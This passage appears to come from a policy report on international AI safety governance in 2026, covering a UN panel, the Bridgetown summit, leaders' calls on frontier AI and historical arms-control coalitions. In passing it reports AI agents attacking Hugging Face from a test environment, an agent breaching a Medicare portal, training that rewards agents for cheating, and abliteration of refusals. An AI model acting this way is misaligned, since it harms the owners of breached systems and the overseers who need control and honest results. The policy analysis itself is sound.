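The Safety Report covers technical risk in more depth, and two editions came out before the Panel published anything. A government that distrusts Britain may more readily accept a text from a body that the whole Assembly chose. But the Panel's work overlaps with the Safety Report enough that the Panel has to justify itself by its membership and audience more than by new science.

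The IPCC narrowed the dispute about the facts of climate change. Its 1995 report found "a discernible human influence" on the climate, and its 2021 report called that influence unequivocal. By then hardly any government disputed this in negotiations. Delegates from small countries without a climate research institute quote the same reports as American delegates. The first assessment, in 1990, also helped lead to the UN climate convention of 1992.

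Denying shared evidence has been easier than the theory predicts. In December 2018 the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let a climate conference "welcome" an IPCC report on 1.5 degrees of warming, without having to refute it. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now roughly 60% higher than in 1990, and in November 2026 the COP31 climate conference in Türkiye ended without an overarching agreement, according to allAfrica's *Guterres Laments COP31 Outcome, Urges Climate Justice From Barbados*. After 38 years of assessments, governments mostly agree on the cause of warming but still argue over who should pay to stop it. We can't observe what emissions would have been without the IPCC, so its reports may have done some good that the emissions totals don't show.

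The same limit applies to AI, since a lack of information was not why the American government refused global rules. Better evidence could help more with narrow questions where interests do not clash much, such as what counts as a serious incident or how to test whether a model helps people build biological weapons.

Governments approve IPCC summaries line by line. The process is slow, and they use it to soften sentences, but by the end they have endorsed the wording. The Panel's findings don't need government approval, so its members can publish quickly and bluntly, but any government can say it never agreed to the text.

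### Too slow, too political, too little data

The *Preliminary Report* cites research in which the length of certain software tasks that AI can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the length doubles two or three times between annual reports. The Panel uses briefs to keep up between reports. The first appeared in an unedited version 26 days after METR's investigation, which is quick for the UN but was possible only because others had already done the investigating.

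The complaint that the Panel is political starts with the Assembly, where governments vote on the members and take regional balance into account. The forty members come from 37 countries and are not the forty people who know most about frontier models. A sceptic could add that Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN technology envoy whose office coordinates the secretariat, also helped to organise the Bridgetown summit, where Guterres used the safety debate to ask for a new framework. The Panel replies that its members act for no government and that the UN neither reviews nor approves their findings. Members from countries as hostile to each other as Iran and Israel did agree on a report, but the real test of the Panel's independence will come when it has to write something that embarrasses the United States or China.

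The lack of company data is harder to answer. The Panel cannot demand a document, enter a laboratory or test an unreleased model. On the day of the brief, Guterres encouraged experts from frontier companies and AI safety institutes to engage with the Panel, according to WAM (2026), but a company can decline or choose what to show. National authorities have stronger powers. Nguyen and colleagues report that the US Federal Trade Commission, a Senate subcommittee and several state attorneys general are investigating the Hugging Face attack, and these bodies can compel testimony and documents. However, they publish what suits their case and have no duty to inform other countries, such as Kenya or Brazil. The Panel would be most useful if national investigators shared their findings with it, but they are not obliged to.

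### What the Secretary-General can do alone

The secretary-general runs the UN's staff and has no vote in any of its organs. Article 99 of the UN Charter lets him bring to the Security Council any matter he thinks may threaten international peace, and the Council's rules then require its president to call a meeting. Guterres used the article over Gaza in December 2023. Two days later the United States vetoed a resolution demanding a ceasefire.

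Guterres has not needed Article 99 to brief the Council on AI, because member states called the meetings. Article 99 would matter after an incident that no member wanted to raise, for instance because the company involved came from a powerful ally. The secretary-general could then force the Council to discuss the incident, but could not force it to make a decision.

He can also mediate privately between governments that accept him, a role known as good offices. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Secretary-General U Thant exchanged messages with both Kennedy and Khrushchev and gave each a way to step back without appearing to yield to the other. If an AI agent from one country disrupted a hostile neighbour's power grid, a secretary-general could pass that country's explanation to the neighbour in the same way. This requires governments to trust the office, which has little of that trust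 now. The main talks on ending the wars in Iran, Ukraine and Gaza have proceeded without the UN, according to The Korea Times' *What will the next leader of the UN need* (2026).

The third is the power to convene, which does not require the Council's permission. Guterres used it for AI five weeks before his term ended.

### The Bridgetown summit

On 23 November 2026 Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, hosted the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety. Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* reported that Gill expected about 150 participants, in the room and online, while other UN material announced more than 250. The UN expected ministers from Norway and Finland, a senior American diplomat, Chinese experts, company leaders, heads of AI safety institutes and Panel members. French President Emmanuel Macron and Microsoft's president, Brad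 Smith, spoke by video. The hosts had left military AI off the agenda and planned no negotiated text.

Much of the day was about countries that buy AI but cannot inspect it. High-income countries have about 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, and low-income countries have six, according to World Bank figures that Gill cited. Mottley wanted an AI company to pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados. She also wanted to make it a condition of buying a model that her government could switch it off in an emergency. Barbados is too small a market to impose such terms, but a group of forty small states might be able to. Macron similarly argued that companies should have to accept common security principles before they get access to markets, dpa-AFX reported.

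The summit ended with the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI skills and equipment in the Global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of graphics processing units (the chips that run AI) for several countries to share, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Guterres has proposed a fund for these purposes and hopes for first pledges of around $3 billion. The Call to Action names no donor, as Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* noted.

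Guterres's main request was for a multilateral AI risk management framework, which he wanted governments to develop within a year. He listed six parts:

- shared safety measures;
- common approaches to testing;
- clear safeguards and standards;
- basic transparency requirements;
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models;
- help for every country to put these into practice.

Gill described the framework as a structure on which countries could build their own safety systems. It would not be a treaty, and Guterres told the summit that he did not want one model for everybody. Under the framework, test results would become comparable across countries and governments would share lessons from serious incidents, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026).

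Five of the six parts could work voluntarily. Governments and companies have written AI standards that way before, and a small country could adopt a ready-made test. Independent oversight is different because overseers need access to the models, most of which are in the United States or China. Neither government had publicly committed to the framework when the summit closed. A year is also very little time for 193 states to negotiate, unless they settle for general principles.

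### No successor yet

The deadline is in November 2027, almost eleven months after Guterres leaves office. He has promised to recommend that his successor pay particular attention to control of AI, according to Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. As of 4 December 2026 he had no successor. The Security Council must recommend a candidate to the Assembly, and it had not agreed on one after ten secret straw polls, according to WPXI's *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general*.

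Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, who heads the UN's trade and development body, led the tenth poll with eleven votes in favour and four against, including two from permanent members. Lana Nusseibeh, a diplomat from the United Arab Emirates, had eight in favour and five against, including one from a permanent member. Rafael Grossi, who runs the IAEA, might have brought the most relevant experience, but three permanent members opposed him.

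The Charter has no procedure for a vacancy on 1 January. Fakti.bg's *The UN Still Has No Successor to Guterres* (2026) reports that diplomats have discussed a short extension for Guterres or an acting secretary-general, and that a former UN official warned a gap could delay senior appointments and the budget. The Panel could keep writing because its mandate comes from the Assembly. The framework has no Assembly mandate, and a caretaker would have little authority to press governments for one.

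## Coalitions of heads of state and government

While the UN waits for a new secretary-general, presidents and prime ministers have taken on some of the work on AI peace and security. Groups of them signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September 2026 and the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. Their officials probably drafted both texts, and ministers could have signed them, which raises the question of what the leaders added.

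### What a leader can add

The usual argument for involving leaders is that they command the whole government. AI concerns the ministries of defence, justice, trade, energy and health as well as digital affairs. A digital minister who promises to share incident reports with other countries can't make the intelligence service hand any over, but a prime minister usually can. When President Nixon gave up American biological weapons in November 1969, his Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep part of the programme, and no diplomat could have overruled them.

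How much of this power a signatory has depends on the country's constitution. Finland's president directs foreign policy together with the government, while the prime minister's cabinet runs most other things, which may be why both leaders signed the September Call. Latvia's president has no power to instruct a ministry. A leader's orders may also lapse after the leader leaves office. Emmanuel Macron, who hosted the Paris meeting, has to leave office in May 2027, and Estonia, Finland and Kenya, whose leaders signed in September, are due to hold national elections the same year. Unlike a treaty, a political commitment would not bind their successors, who could let it lapse without announcing it.

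Leaders also risk their own reputations. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1994 that a leader who backs down from a public position loses support at home, which makes public positions more believable. In survey experiments that Michael Tomz published in 2007, Americans thought less of a president who threatened to use force and then backed down than of one who had stayed out of the crisis. Voters notice a threat of war, but hardly any will notice that a government has failed to "explore" an institution, so the penalty for breaking a promise on AI is probably tiny.

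This is why critics call such promises symbolic, and a meeting in December supports their view. On 2 December, Macron, Finnish president Alexander Stubb and Dutch prime minister Rob Jetten met Ursula von der Leyen and eight large European companies at the Élysée, the French president's office, to speed up AI in Europe. All three leaders' countries had signed in Paris three weeks earlier. Macron said Europeans wanted to win the race against the United States and China and could do so, according to Boursorama's *Huit géants industriels européens s'engagent sur des projets* (2026). Mistral AI, a French developer that had also signed the Paris Call, will work with the Dutch chip-machine maker ASML on computing capacity for advanced models. This is consistent with both Calls, which don't ask anyone to slow down, and Europe might have more say over safety if it had frontier models of its own. But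 Guterres had warned the Security Council about an uncontrolled race only eight days before the meeting, and the leaders faced no visible consequences for joining that race.

Leaders' access to company executives is easier to demonstrate. Macron got Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, into the same discussion as several prime ministers, which a junior minister would struggle to do. Leaders can also discuss bolder proposals with each other than their officials would dare to raise. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev discussed abolishing all nuclear weapons, which neither delegation had expected. They failed to agree because of American plans for missile defence, and diplomats needed another fourteen months to finish a treaty on one class of missiles. Access also benefits companies, because a chief executive who can speak to a president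 has a better chance of softening a text than one who writes to a ministry.

Finally, a leader's schedule creates a deadline. Officials can argue over a paragraph for years unless somebody has to announce it on a set date. The September Call came out during the General Assembly, and the Paris Call on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, an annual conference. Such a date helps officials finish the text but does little for the work afterwards, because the leaders usually leave no staff behind. At Gleneagles in 2005, the G8 promised to help raise yearly aid to Africa by $25 billion by 2010. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which tracks aid, put the actual increase at less than half of that. The OECD could measure the shortfall because the promise included an amount and a year, while the two AI texts include neither.

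### The Call for Control, clause by clause

Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre and Stubb launched a one-page text. After a short preamble, the leaders make three numbered requests: one to companies, one to governments and regional organisations, and one to UN members. They make no commitments of their own, which is odd because nearly all of them represent UN members, so two of the three requests are partly addressed to their own governments.

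The leaders want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, "with qualified evaluators granted sufficient access to assess risks", according to the text on the Finnish president's website. The text doesn't define a frontier model, so it is unclear which companies it covers, and it doesn't specify who decides which evaluators are qualified. "Sufficient access" could mean typing questions into a finished product, or it could mean access to the weights, the training records and the logs of what agents did inside the company. METR's investigators could reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face only because they had the second kind of access. The leaders also don't say what should happen to a model that fails its tests.

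A bigger gap is that the leaders demand "pre-deployment" testing but no rules for testing safely. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from a test environment before release, during the kind of activity the leaders want to make mandatory. A requirement to test before release alone would not have stopped the attack.

The text calls on governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can get expertise and trusted evaluation. It does not define a serious incident, set a deadline or name anyone to receive the reports. Under this wording, OpenAI could have decided in good faith that the Medicare breach was too minor to report abroad. The passage on expertise addresses a concern of countries such as Kenya and South Africa, but it includes no funding.

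The third request is the most ambitious but the most weakly worded. The leaders ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. A government could satisfy this request just by discussing the idea. The leaders don't specify which capabilities would count, who would measure them or what states would do once they had met. They also don't address timing. The developer is normally the first to know that a model has crossed a threshold, and may know months before release, so an institution that learned only about released models would convene states too late.

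Sources differ on how many countries signed the Call. The launch page lists 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries, probably because two of the names were from Finland. She listed the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India among the countries that had not signed. Leaders of other countries can still sign, but the 22 names from launch day remain the safest figure to use.

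The leaders set no date for a second meeting and put nobody in charge of following up. Since then, they have relied on events organized by others, such as the Bridgetown summit and the Paris meeting, whose signatories cited the September text as groundwork for their own text.

### From Évian to Paris

The Paris Call grew out of the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies, which France chaired in 2026. In the week before the G7 summit at Évian in June, Macron and Canadian prime minister Mark Carney agreed to "ensure robust coordination on AI safety", according to the Prime Minister of Canada (2026). On 17 June, political leaders at Évian talked with the heads of AI companies, and ABC Color describes the Paris meeting as a continuation of those contacts. OpenAI's agent got into Medicare's portal a day after Évian, and Hugging Face announced the attack on its platform a month later.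 AI safety was therefore already on the leaders' agenda before these incidents, which probably made it more urgent.

Around fifty people took part on 9 November, many of them by video. The resulting text is longer than the September one and, unlike it, contains commitments by the signatories themselves.

| Subject | Call for Control, September | Paris Call, November |
|---|---|---|
| Companies among the signatories | None | Nine or ten |
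| Outside testing | Mandatory before release | Developers support it "where appropriate" |
| Training and internal use | Nothing | Developers must be able to shut a model down |
| Incident reports | Governments should share them | Signatories see the value of sharing them and will explore a mechanism |
| Liability | Nothing | Governments see a need to clarify it, including across borders |
| Whistleblowers | Nothing | Governments offer confidential channels |
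| A new institution | UN members should explore one | Nothing |
| Timetable and penalties | None | None |

The full text, in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), has a few promises that an outsider could check. The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. Developers commit to shutdown mechanisms "including during training and internal use", which closes the gap that the word "pre-deployment" left in September. Governments commit to confidential channels for employees who want to report systemic risks. This last promise could change more in Bahrain than in France, Finland and the Netherlands, where it would change little because a 2019 EU directive already requires such channels for many breaches of EU law.

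Other passages are much looser. All signatories commit to strict compliance with the safety standards of national authorities, with independent evaluation, but some countries may have no such standards to comply with. Developers promise to support outside evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that allows no outside evaluation today could continue to refuse it and still claim to have kept its promise. The shutdown promise covers only operations within a developer's control, which excludes downloaded copies of open models. The signatories acknowledge the problem of abliteration, which means altering a downloaded model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, but they don't say what they will do about it.

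One practical advantage of the Paris text over the September one is that its signatories want to use the network of national AI institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The institutes already test models, so the work on evaluation doesn't depend on follow-up by a president's office. The promises on liability and incident reports have no comparable institution to carry them out. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out that the Élysée communiqué has neither a timetable nor a system of sanctions.

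Macron had used the same method, and nearly the same name, in November 2018 for the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, which both governments and companies signed. The United States stayed out under President Trump but joined in 2021 under President Biden, so an open list can gain an important member when a government changes. China and Russia never joined the Paris Call.

### Six, nine or eighteen

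Reports disagree about how many governments signed in Paris. According to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), the Canadian prime minister's office named six: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also listed ten companies and four civil society organisations, among them LawZero, which Yoshua Bengio founded. The Dutch government's page, from the morning of 10 November, lists nine governments and nine companies, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omitting Sakana AI, a Japanese company.

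Six is the more reliable count of the governments that signed. The nine on the Dutch page are France and the eight countries whose leaders took part in the meeting, so the page probably confuses taking part with signing. The three extra governments may instead have agreed to sign and been slow to confirm it, but *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) still reported six that evening. Remarks by the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, after the meeting also fit the shorter list. According to Libnanews, she defended closer technical cooperation but stressed that states could choose different ways of monitoring models.

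Macron later spoke of 18 leaders. He may have used the longer list, with its nine governments and nine companies, and counted chief executives as leaders. The declaration is still open, so more people may also have signed by then. Neither explanation is confirmed, and the figure doesn't necessarily mean 18 governments.

Five of the six confirmed governments had already signed the September Call, and the sixth is the host, so Macron added companies to the coalition but hardly any states. Fifteen countries from the September list are missing, including Germany, Australia and Singapore.

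Several participants left without signing. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part, as did representatives of the UN and the OECD. Macron wrote afterwards that he had obtained commitments "from everyone", but this was not true of the United States, which did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, the list of participants included no official EU representative, although the EU has the most detailed AI law of any large market.

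France and Canada are the only G7 countries confirmed as signatories. The G7 started this process but is unlikely to carry it further in 2027, when the United States takes over the presidency, because the US government rejects global rules on AI. The process could instead continue under the British G20 presidency that year, which Ed Miliband had already mentioned to the Security Council. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the Paris meeting that AI would be at the forefront of the presidency and that the UK's AI Security Institute could contribute its expertise. The G20 includes both the United States and China, so an agreement there would be more valuable but harder to reach.

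### What the critics say

The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a non-profit in Paris, says the Paris Call has no means of enforcement, and Stanciuc points out that it has no shared risk limits. CeSIA had already helped organise an appeal in September 2025 for governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026. Without shared limits, a developer could test a model, find that it helps people make a biological weapon, publish the non-sensitive part of the result and release the model anyway, as long as no national rule forbade it. At the Seoul summit in 2024, companies had at least promised to set their own limits.

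The French presidency presents the declaration as the first to bring together commitments by companies for a coordinated international response, ABC Color reports. That claim is hard to reconcile with the Seoul summit, which the declaration itself mentions (Élysée, *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026). A better defence of the declaration would be that governments need common measurements before they can set common limits. If two institutes test the same model and get different results, their governments can't agree on whether it has crossed a line. This is a good argument for subtle abilities such as deception, but a weaker one for help with biological weapons, which governments could agree to prohibit first and refine the tests later.

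AlgorithmWatch, the Berlin group that wants existing law enforced, criticized the September Call. Its head, Matthias Spielkamp, welcomed the attempt to avert danger but said politicians had overlooked that they are losing control of the companies that make the technology, not of the technology itself, cash.ch reported. The UN's scientific panel would disagree with the second part, since it found that training can reward agents for cheating even when nobody at the company wants that. But his complaint about politicians applies directly to one signatory, von der Leyen. She heads the Commission, which since August 2026 has been able to fine the makers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover under the EU's AI Act, without needing a new institution.

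Most of the other signatories have fewer means of enforcement. A prime minister in a country with the rule of law can't order prosecutors to charge a chief executive, and many of these countries have no AI statute to enforce. They could pass one, but neither the September Call nor the Paris Call obliges them to. This seems to me a worse omission than the lack of a world institution, because each country could start legislating on its own.

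### What former leaders can do

In June 1994, Jimmy Carter, who had been out of office for thirteen years, went to Pyongyang to talk to Kim Il Sung about North Korea's nuclear programme. A visit by President Clinton would have given Kim a diplomatic victory. Carter came back with an offer to freeze the programme, and the two governments turned it into an agreement that October. The agreement broke down in 2002. Carter could meet an enemy and explore a deal with little diplomatic risk to his government, but only Clinton could accept it.

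Leader networks try to make this kind of help available permanently. Four of them are relevant to AI and peace.

| Network | Members | Work on AI |
|---|---|---|
| The Elders | A small group of former presidents, senior UN officials and campaigners | A proposal in May 2023 for an international AI safety agency |
| Club de Madrid | More than 100 former presidents and prime ministers of democracies | Meetings and papers on AI, democracy and digital rights, mainly in 2019 and 2020 |
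| European Leadership Network | Former and serving politicians, military officers and diplomats | Research on AI in nuclear command |
| Asia-Pacific Leadership Network | Former ministers, officers and diplomats, and scholars | Research and discussion on military AI and nuclear risk |

The Elders went furthest. More than three years before the Call for Control, they urged governments to have the UN General Assembly ask the International Law Commission, the UN body that prepares such texts, to draft a treaty creating an International AI Safety Agency. They named the IAEA as a model, a comparison Støre also made in 2026. Their proposal was more precise than his, specifying a drafter and a procedure, because they did not have to win over twenty governments or worry about an AI company at home. However, they had no vote in the Assembly, and no government made the request.

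Individual Elders have also endorsed other people's campaigns. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland who chaired the group until 2024, signed the appeal for red lines that CeSIA helped to organise. A serving prime minister would have found signing difficult, since journalists could have asked which models she was going to ban.

Club de Madrid has the most former heads of government, but it came to AI through its main subject, democracy. Its 2019 policy dialogue covered digital technology and the future of democracy, and in 2020 it worked with the Boston Global Forum, an American think tank, on rights in societies that use AI. This work is useful background for legislators but has little to do with loss of control or a military AI race.

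The two regional networks are closer to the subject of peace, although most of their members never led a country. Both began in 2011 out of concern about nuclear weapons. In 2023 work for the European network, Alice Saltini compared how the five permanent members of the Security Council think about AI in nuclear command, which these governments rarely discuss openly. The Asia-Pacific network, with its secretariat in Seoul, has Chinese, Indian and Pakistani members, so it can bring together people from rival nuclear powers to discuss how software might shorten the time for a decision, even when their governments are barely talking. Such meetings rarely leave a public record, and it is hard to say whether any of them has changed a government's plans for AI.

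Former leaders could be more useful after a summit than before it. The Elders have an office in London and don't have to run for election, while the Call for Control has no office and no date for its next meeting. In September 2027, a network of former leaders could ask all 22 signatories what they had done about testing, incident reports and the proposed institution, then publish the answers. This would cost very little, and the signatories' reputations would depend partly on their answers. Companies would not have to reply, so the network would learn much more about governments than about the models.

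## Earlier leader coalitions on nuclear weapons, landmines and online violence

The Call for Control and the Paris Call are too recent to judge by their results. Four earlier coalitions are old enough, and their leaders faced difficulties similar to those facing Stubb and Macron. Powerful states stayed out of all four at some point, and in one case private companies held the technology. All four coalitions claimed successes. How much credit they deserve depends on what their members did themselves and what would have happened without the coalitions.

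| Coalition | Who started it | Who stayed out | What members did themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-Nation Initiative, from 1984 | A network of parliamentarians | All five recognised nuclear powers | Appealed to the nuclear powers and offered to verify a test ban |
| Nuclear Security Summits, 2010 to 2016 | US President Barack Obama | Iran and North Korea; Russia in 2016 | Gave up or better protected their own nuclear material |
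| Ottawa process, 1996 to 1997 | Canada's foreign minister, with campaigners | The United States, Russia, China and India | Stopped using mines and destroyed their stocks |
| Christchurch Call, from 2019 | New Zealand and France | China and Russia; the United States until 2021 | Passed laws, while the companies changed their systems |

### Six leaders and a nuclear test ban

Parliamentarians for World Order, a network of more than 600 members of parliament in 33 countries, started the Six-Nation Initiative. In 1983, the network sent its officers around the world with secret drafts of an appeal to the nuclear powers. This work took a year, and on 22 May 1984 the leaders of Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania issued a joint statement, as Pendergrast reported in *Non-aligned nations urge disarmament* (1984). The leaders asked the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France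 and China to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and then to cut their arsenals.

The historian Eirini Karamouzi (2019), in *'At last, our voice is heard in the world'*, describes the appeal's cool reception in the West. Margaret Thatcher preferred balanced reductions to freezes that might not be verifiable, and the French doubted that the six had the means to verify compliance. Western governments also found it hypocritical that Argentina, India and Tanzania had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Moscow approved of the appeal because it resembled Soviet proposals, which probably did not help it in Washington.

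In 1985 the six proposed that the superpowers suspend nuclear tests for twelve months and, in response to the doubts about verification, offered to do the monitoring themselves. Seismometers, which record ground movements, can detect a large underground explosion from another continent, but a small one is hard to tell from an earthquake unless the instruments are nearby. The location of the monitoring stations therefore mattered, but the English and Spanish texts of the leaders' joint message to Reagan and Gorbachev differ on it. In the English text, Alfonsín, Gandhi and colleagues propose verification "on our territories". In the Spanish text of 29 October 1985, Alfonsín, de la Madrid and colleagues (1986) write "en vuestros territorios", meaning "on your territories". By August 1986 the six were clearly offering to set up, staff and pay for stations in both the United States and the Soviet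 Union.

Neither government accepted the offer. The Soviet Union had stopped testing on 6 August 1985 and wanted the Americans simply to do the same, but the Reagan administration kept testing.

A private American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, got further than the six leaders. It signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences in May 1986, and in July American seismologists set up instruments near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. The six leaders' first offer, made months earlier, may have made the idea of foreign monitors more familiar in Moscow, but any influence was probably small. The scientists had their own contact in Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev, and their first station was working before the six made their detailed offer. Karamouzi does not connect the two efforts.

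When the superpowers resumed arms talks in January 1985, an Indian official said the initiative "possibly had something to do with it", according to the Los Angeles Times (1985). The six members later claimed that, by influencing public opinion, they had played a crucial role in the treaty of December 1987 that abolished American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. Karamouzi calls a causal link "quite a stretch". The treaty owed much more to Gorbachev, who came to power in March 1985 and wanted to reduce the cost of the arms race. The six had also campaigned mainly for an end to nuclear tests, which the United States continued until 1992. They kept campaigning after the treaty, suggesting in Stockholm in January 1988 that the UN monitor a test ban, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Disarmament call*. They also issued a fifth-anniversary declaration, which the United Nations (1989) circulated.

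Karamouzi still considers the initiative a success by its founders' own goals, which were to inform parliamentarians, educate the public, and reach nuclear powers, peace campaigners and scientists at the same time. The founders could have met these goals even if the number of nuclear weapons rose.

The six leaders gave up little themselves. Greek prime minister Andreas Papandreou renewed the agreement on American bases for five years and quietly dropped his demand that the United States remove its nuclear warheads from Greece. In Karamouzi's account, the peace campaign let him satisfy anti-American voters without leaving NATO. India, which had exploded a nuclear device in 1974, kept its option to build nuclear weapons.

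### The Nuclear Security Summits

In April 2010 Obama invited leaders to Washington to prevent terrorists from getting nuclear material, and he asked them to deal with their own countries' stocks. Highly enriched uranium, in which at least 20% of the atoms are of the kind that sustains a chain reaction, can be used in a bomb. Dozens of countries had also used it in research reactors, some of them on poorly guarded campuses. A country can get rid of it by converting the reactor to less enriched fuel and then diluting the old fuel or shipping it to the United States or Russia. Further summits followed in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington in 2016.

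Leaders issued joint communiqués at the summits, but the main method was for each leader to bring a pledge. Diplomats called these national pledges "house gifts", and from 2012 groups of countries also brought joint pledges, called "gift baskets" (Davenport, 2018, *The Nuclear Security Summits*). There were 13 joint pledges in 2012, 14 in 2014 and 21 in 2016, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Summit at a Glance*. All 53 participating states made a national pledge at one or more of the summits. No leader wanted to be the only one with nothing to announce, and the others would ask about the last pledge at the next summit two years later.

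Governments kept most of these promises. They had completed about 80% of the 2010 pledges by February 2012 and 95% by 2014, a figure that the Nuclear Security Summit website attributes to research organisations. The White House (2016) counted over 260 pledges from the first three summits and said that governments had carried out more than three-quarters of them. That share is lower because it includes newer pledges, and it is the host's own count. More importantly, each country chose what to promise, so a government could score well by pledging something it had already planned. A training course also counted as much as the removal of enough uranium for a bomb.

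The quantities of nuclear material are better evidence. Countries removed or disposed of more than 3.2 tonnes of vulnerable highly enriched uranium and plutonium, according to the summit website, and the Obama administration (2016) said more than a dozen nations had got rid of all they had. The White House's *Fact Sheet on Joint Statement on High-Density Fuel Development* says Latin America and the Caribbean became the first large region cleared of highly enriched uranium in this period, after Argentina diluted its last stock. A region counts as cleared if no country there holds more than a kilogram.

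Counting countries in this way can also mislead. In 2013 the Dutch authorities decided to keep about 6 kg of old reactor uranium in a secure national store, which they considered the safest and cheapest solution. The Netherlands therefore could not be counted among the countries free of the material, although shipping the uranium abroad might not have made anyone safer.

Some of the progress would have happened without the summits. The United States had run a programme to remove such material since 2004, and Bulgaria, Latvia and Romania had given theirs up before the first summit. Ukraine is better evidence of the summits' influence. Its president promised in Washington to remove all the country's highly enriched uranium by the next summit, and the last of it left in March 2012, a few days before the leaders met in Seoul and two years before Russia invaded Crimea. The promises also depended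 on politics. Belarus agreed in late 2010 to give up its uranium but suspended the work the following year after the United States imposed sanctions.

Russia took part in the first three Nuclear Security Summits but announced in late 2014 that it would skip the fourth. It argued that the summits had largely served their purpose and that the IAEA should take the lead. By then, its relations with the United States had collapsed over Ukraine, and it also ended most of the two countries' joint work on guarding Russian nuclear sites. The 2016 summit went ahead without Russia, which had the largest stock of weapons-usable nuclear material.

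A Nuclear Security Contact Group took over some of the follow-up. Its mandate, published by the US government's GovInfo service (2016), is for senior officials to meet every year alongside the IAEA's general conference and assess whether countries have kept their pledges. In 2005, governments had negotiated a stronger version of the main convention on protecting nuclear material. The summits pressed governments to ratify it, and it came into force on 8 May 2016. NTI's *2016 Nuclear Security Summit Progress Report* noted that many countries still had not joined the nuclear security treaties or fully carried them out.

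Progress slowed without the leaders, though part of the reason is that the remaining cases are harder. The number of countries with at least a kilogram of weapons-usable material fell from 32 in 2012 to 24 in 2016 and 22 in 2018, and was still 22 in 2023. But the countries that had removed their uranium did not reacquire it, because a later government can quietly ignore a promise to guard material much more easily than it can get the material back.

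### Landmines and the Ottawa process

An anti-personnel mine explodes when a person steps on it or comes near it, and can stay live for decades after a war. In May 1996, governments reviewing a 1980 convention on conventional weapons failed to ban these mines because their decisions required consensus. More than 40 states already wanted a ban. Canada invited the supporters to Ottawa in October, and in his closing speech its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, asked all governments to come back and sign a treaty before the end of 1997. He had not told the other governments beforehand.

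Maslen and Herby (1998), in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*, who represented the Red Cross at the final negotiations, describe how governments met the deadline:

- Austria circulated a first draft within weeks.
- In February 1997, 111 governments discussed the text in Vienna, and in April, 121 argued about verification in Bonn.
- In June, 97 of the 156 states at a meeting in Brussels signed a declaration that set out the aims of a ban. Only those 97 and any later supporters could vote at the final conference.
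- In September the conference met in Oslo under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote, and it finished in less than three weeks.
- In December, 121 governments signed in Ottawa, or 122 according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Ottawa Treaty*.

The voting rule mattered as much as the deadline. In Oslo, the United States asked for exceptions for the defence of South Korea and for mines packed together with anti-vehicle mines, and the other delegations refused. Under consensus, the United States could have blocked the treaty until it got these exceptions. Oslo did not require consensus, so the United States could only accept the text or stay out, and it stayed out. The supporters got a ban without exceptions but lost the United States, and Russia and China had never joined the effort.

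This was a coalition of foreign ministers rather than heads of government, although Canadian prime minister Jean Chrétien backed Axworthy. It also relied on the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of private organisations that had worked for a ban since 1992 and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1997. Governments had disagreed on whether a humanitarian treaty needed inspections, and they settled for yearly reports by each state and the possibility of fact-finding missions. To fill the gap this left, the campaign began publishing Landmine Monitor, its own yearly count of mine use, stocks and victims.

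The number of governments that laid mines fell sharply. Landmine Monitor's researchers confirmed use by 17 states between 1997 and 1999, but Landmine Monitor (2021) found new use by only one government's forces, Myanmar's. Adam Bower, a political scientist, argues in *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2015) that the treaty created a standard that also changed how countries that hadn't joined behaved, including the United States. In an earlier paper, Bower pointed out that the number of armed conflicts had not fallen nearly as fast, so fewer wars can't explain the change.

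The fall in stockpiles is even clearer. Ninety-four treaty members have finished destroying their stockpiles, a total of more than 55 million mines, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). Human Rights Watch helped found the campaign, so it has an interest in showing that the ban works, but governments did destroy mines they could have kept.

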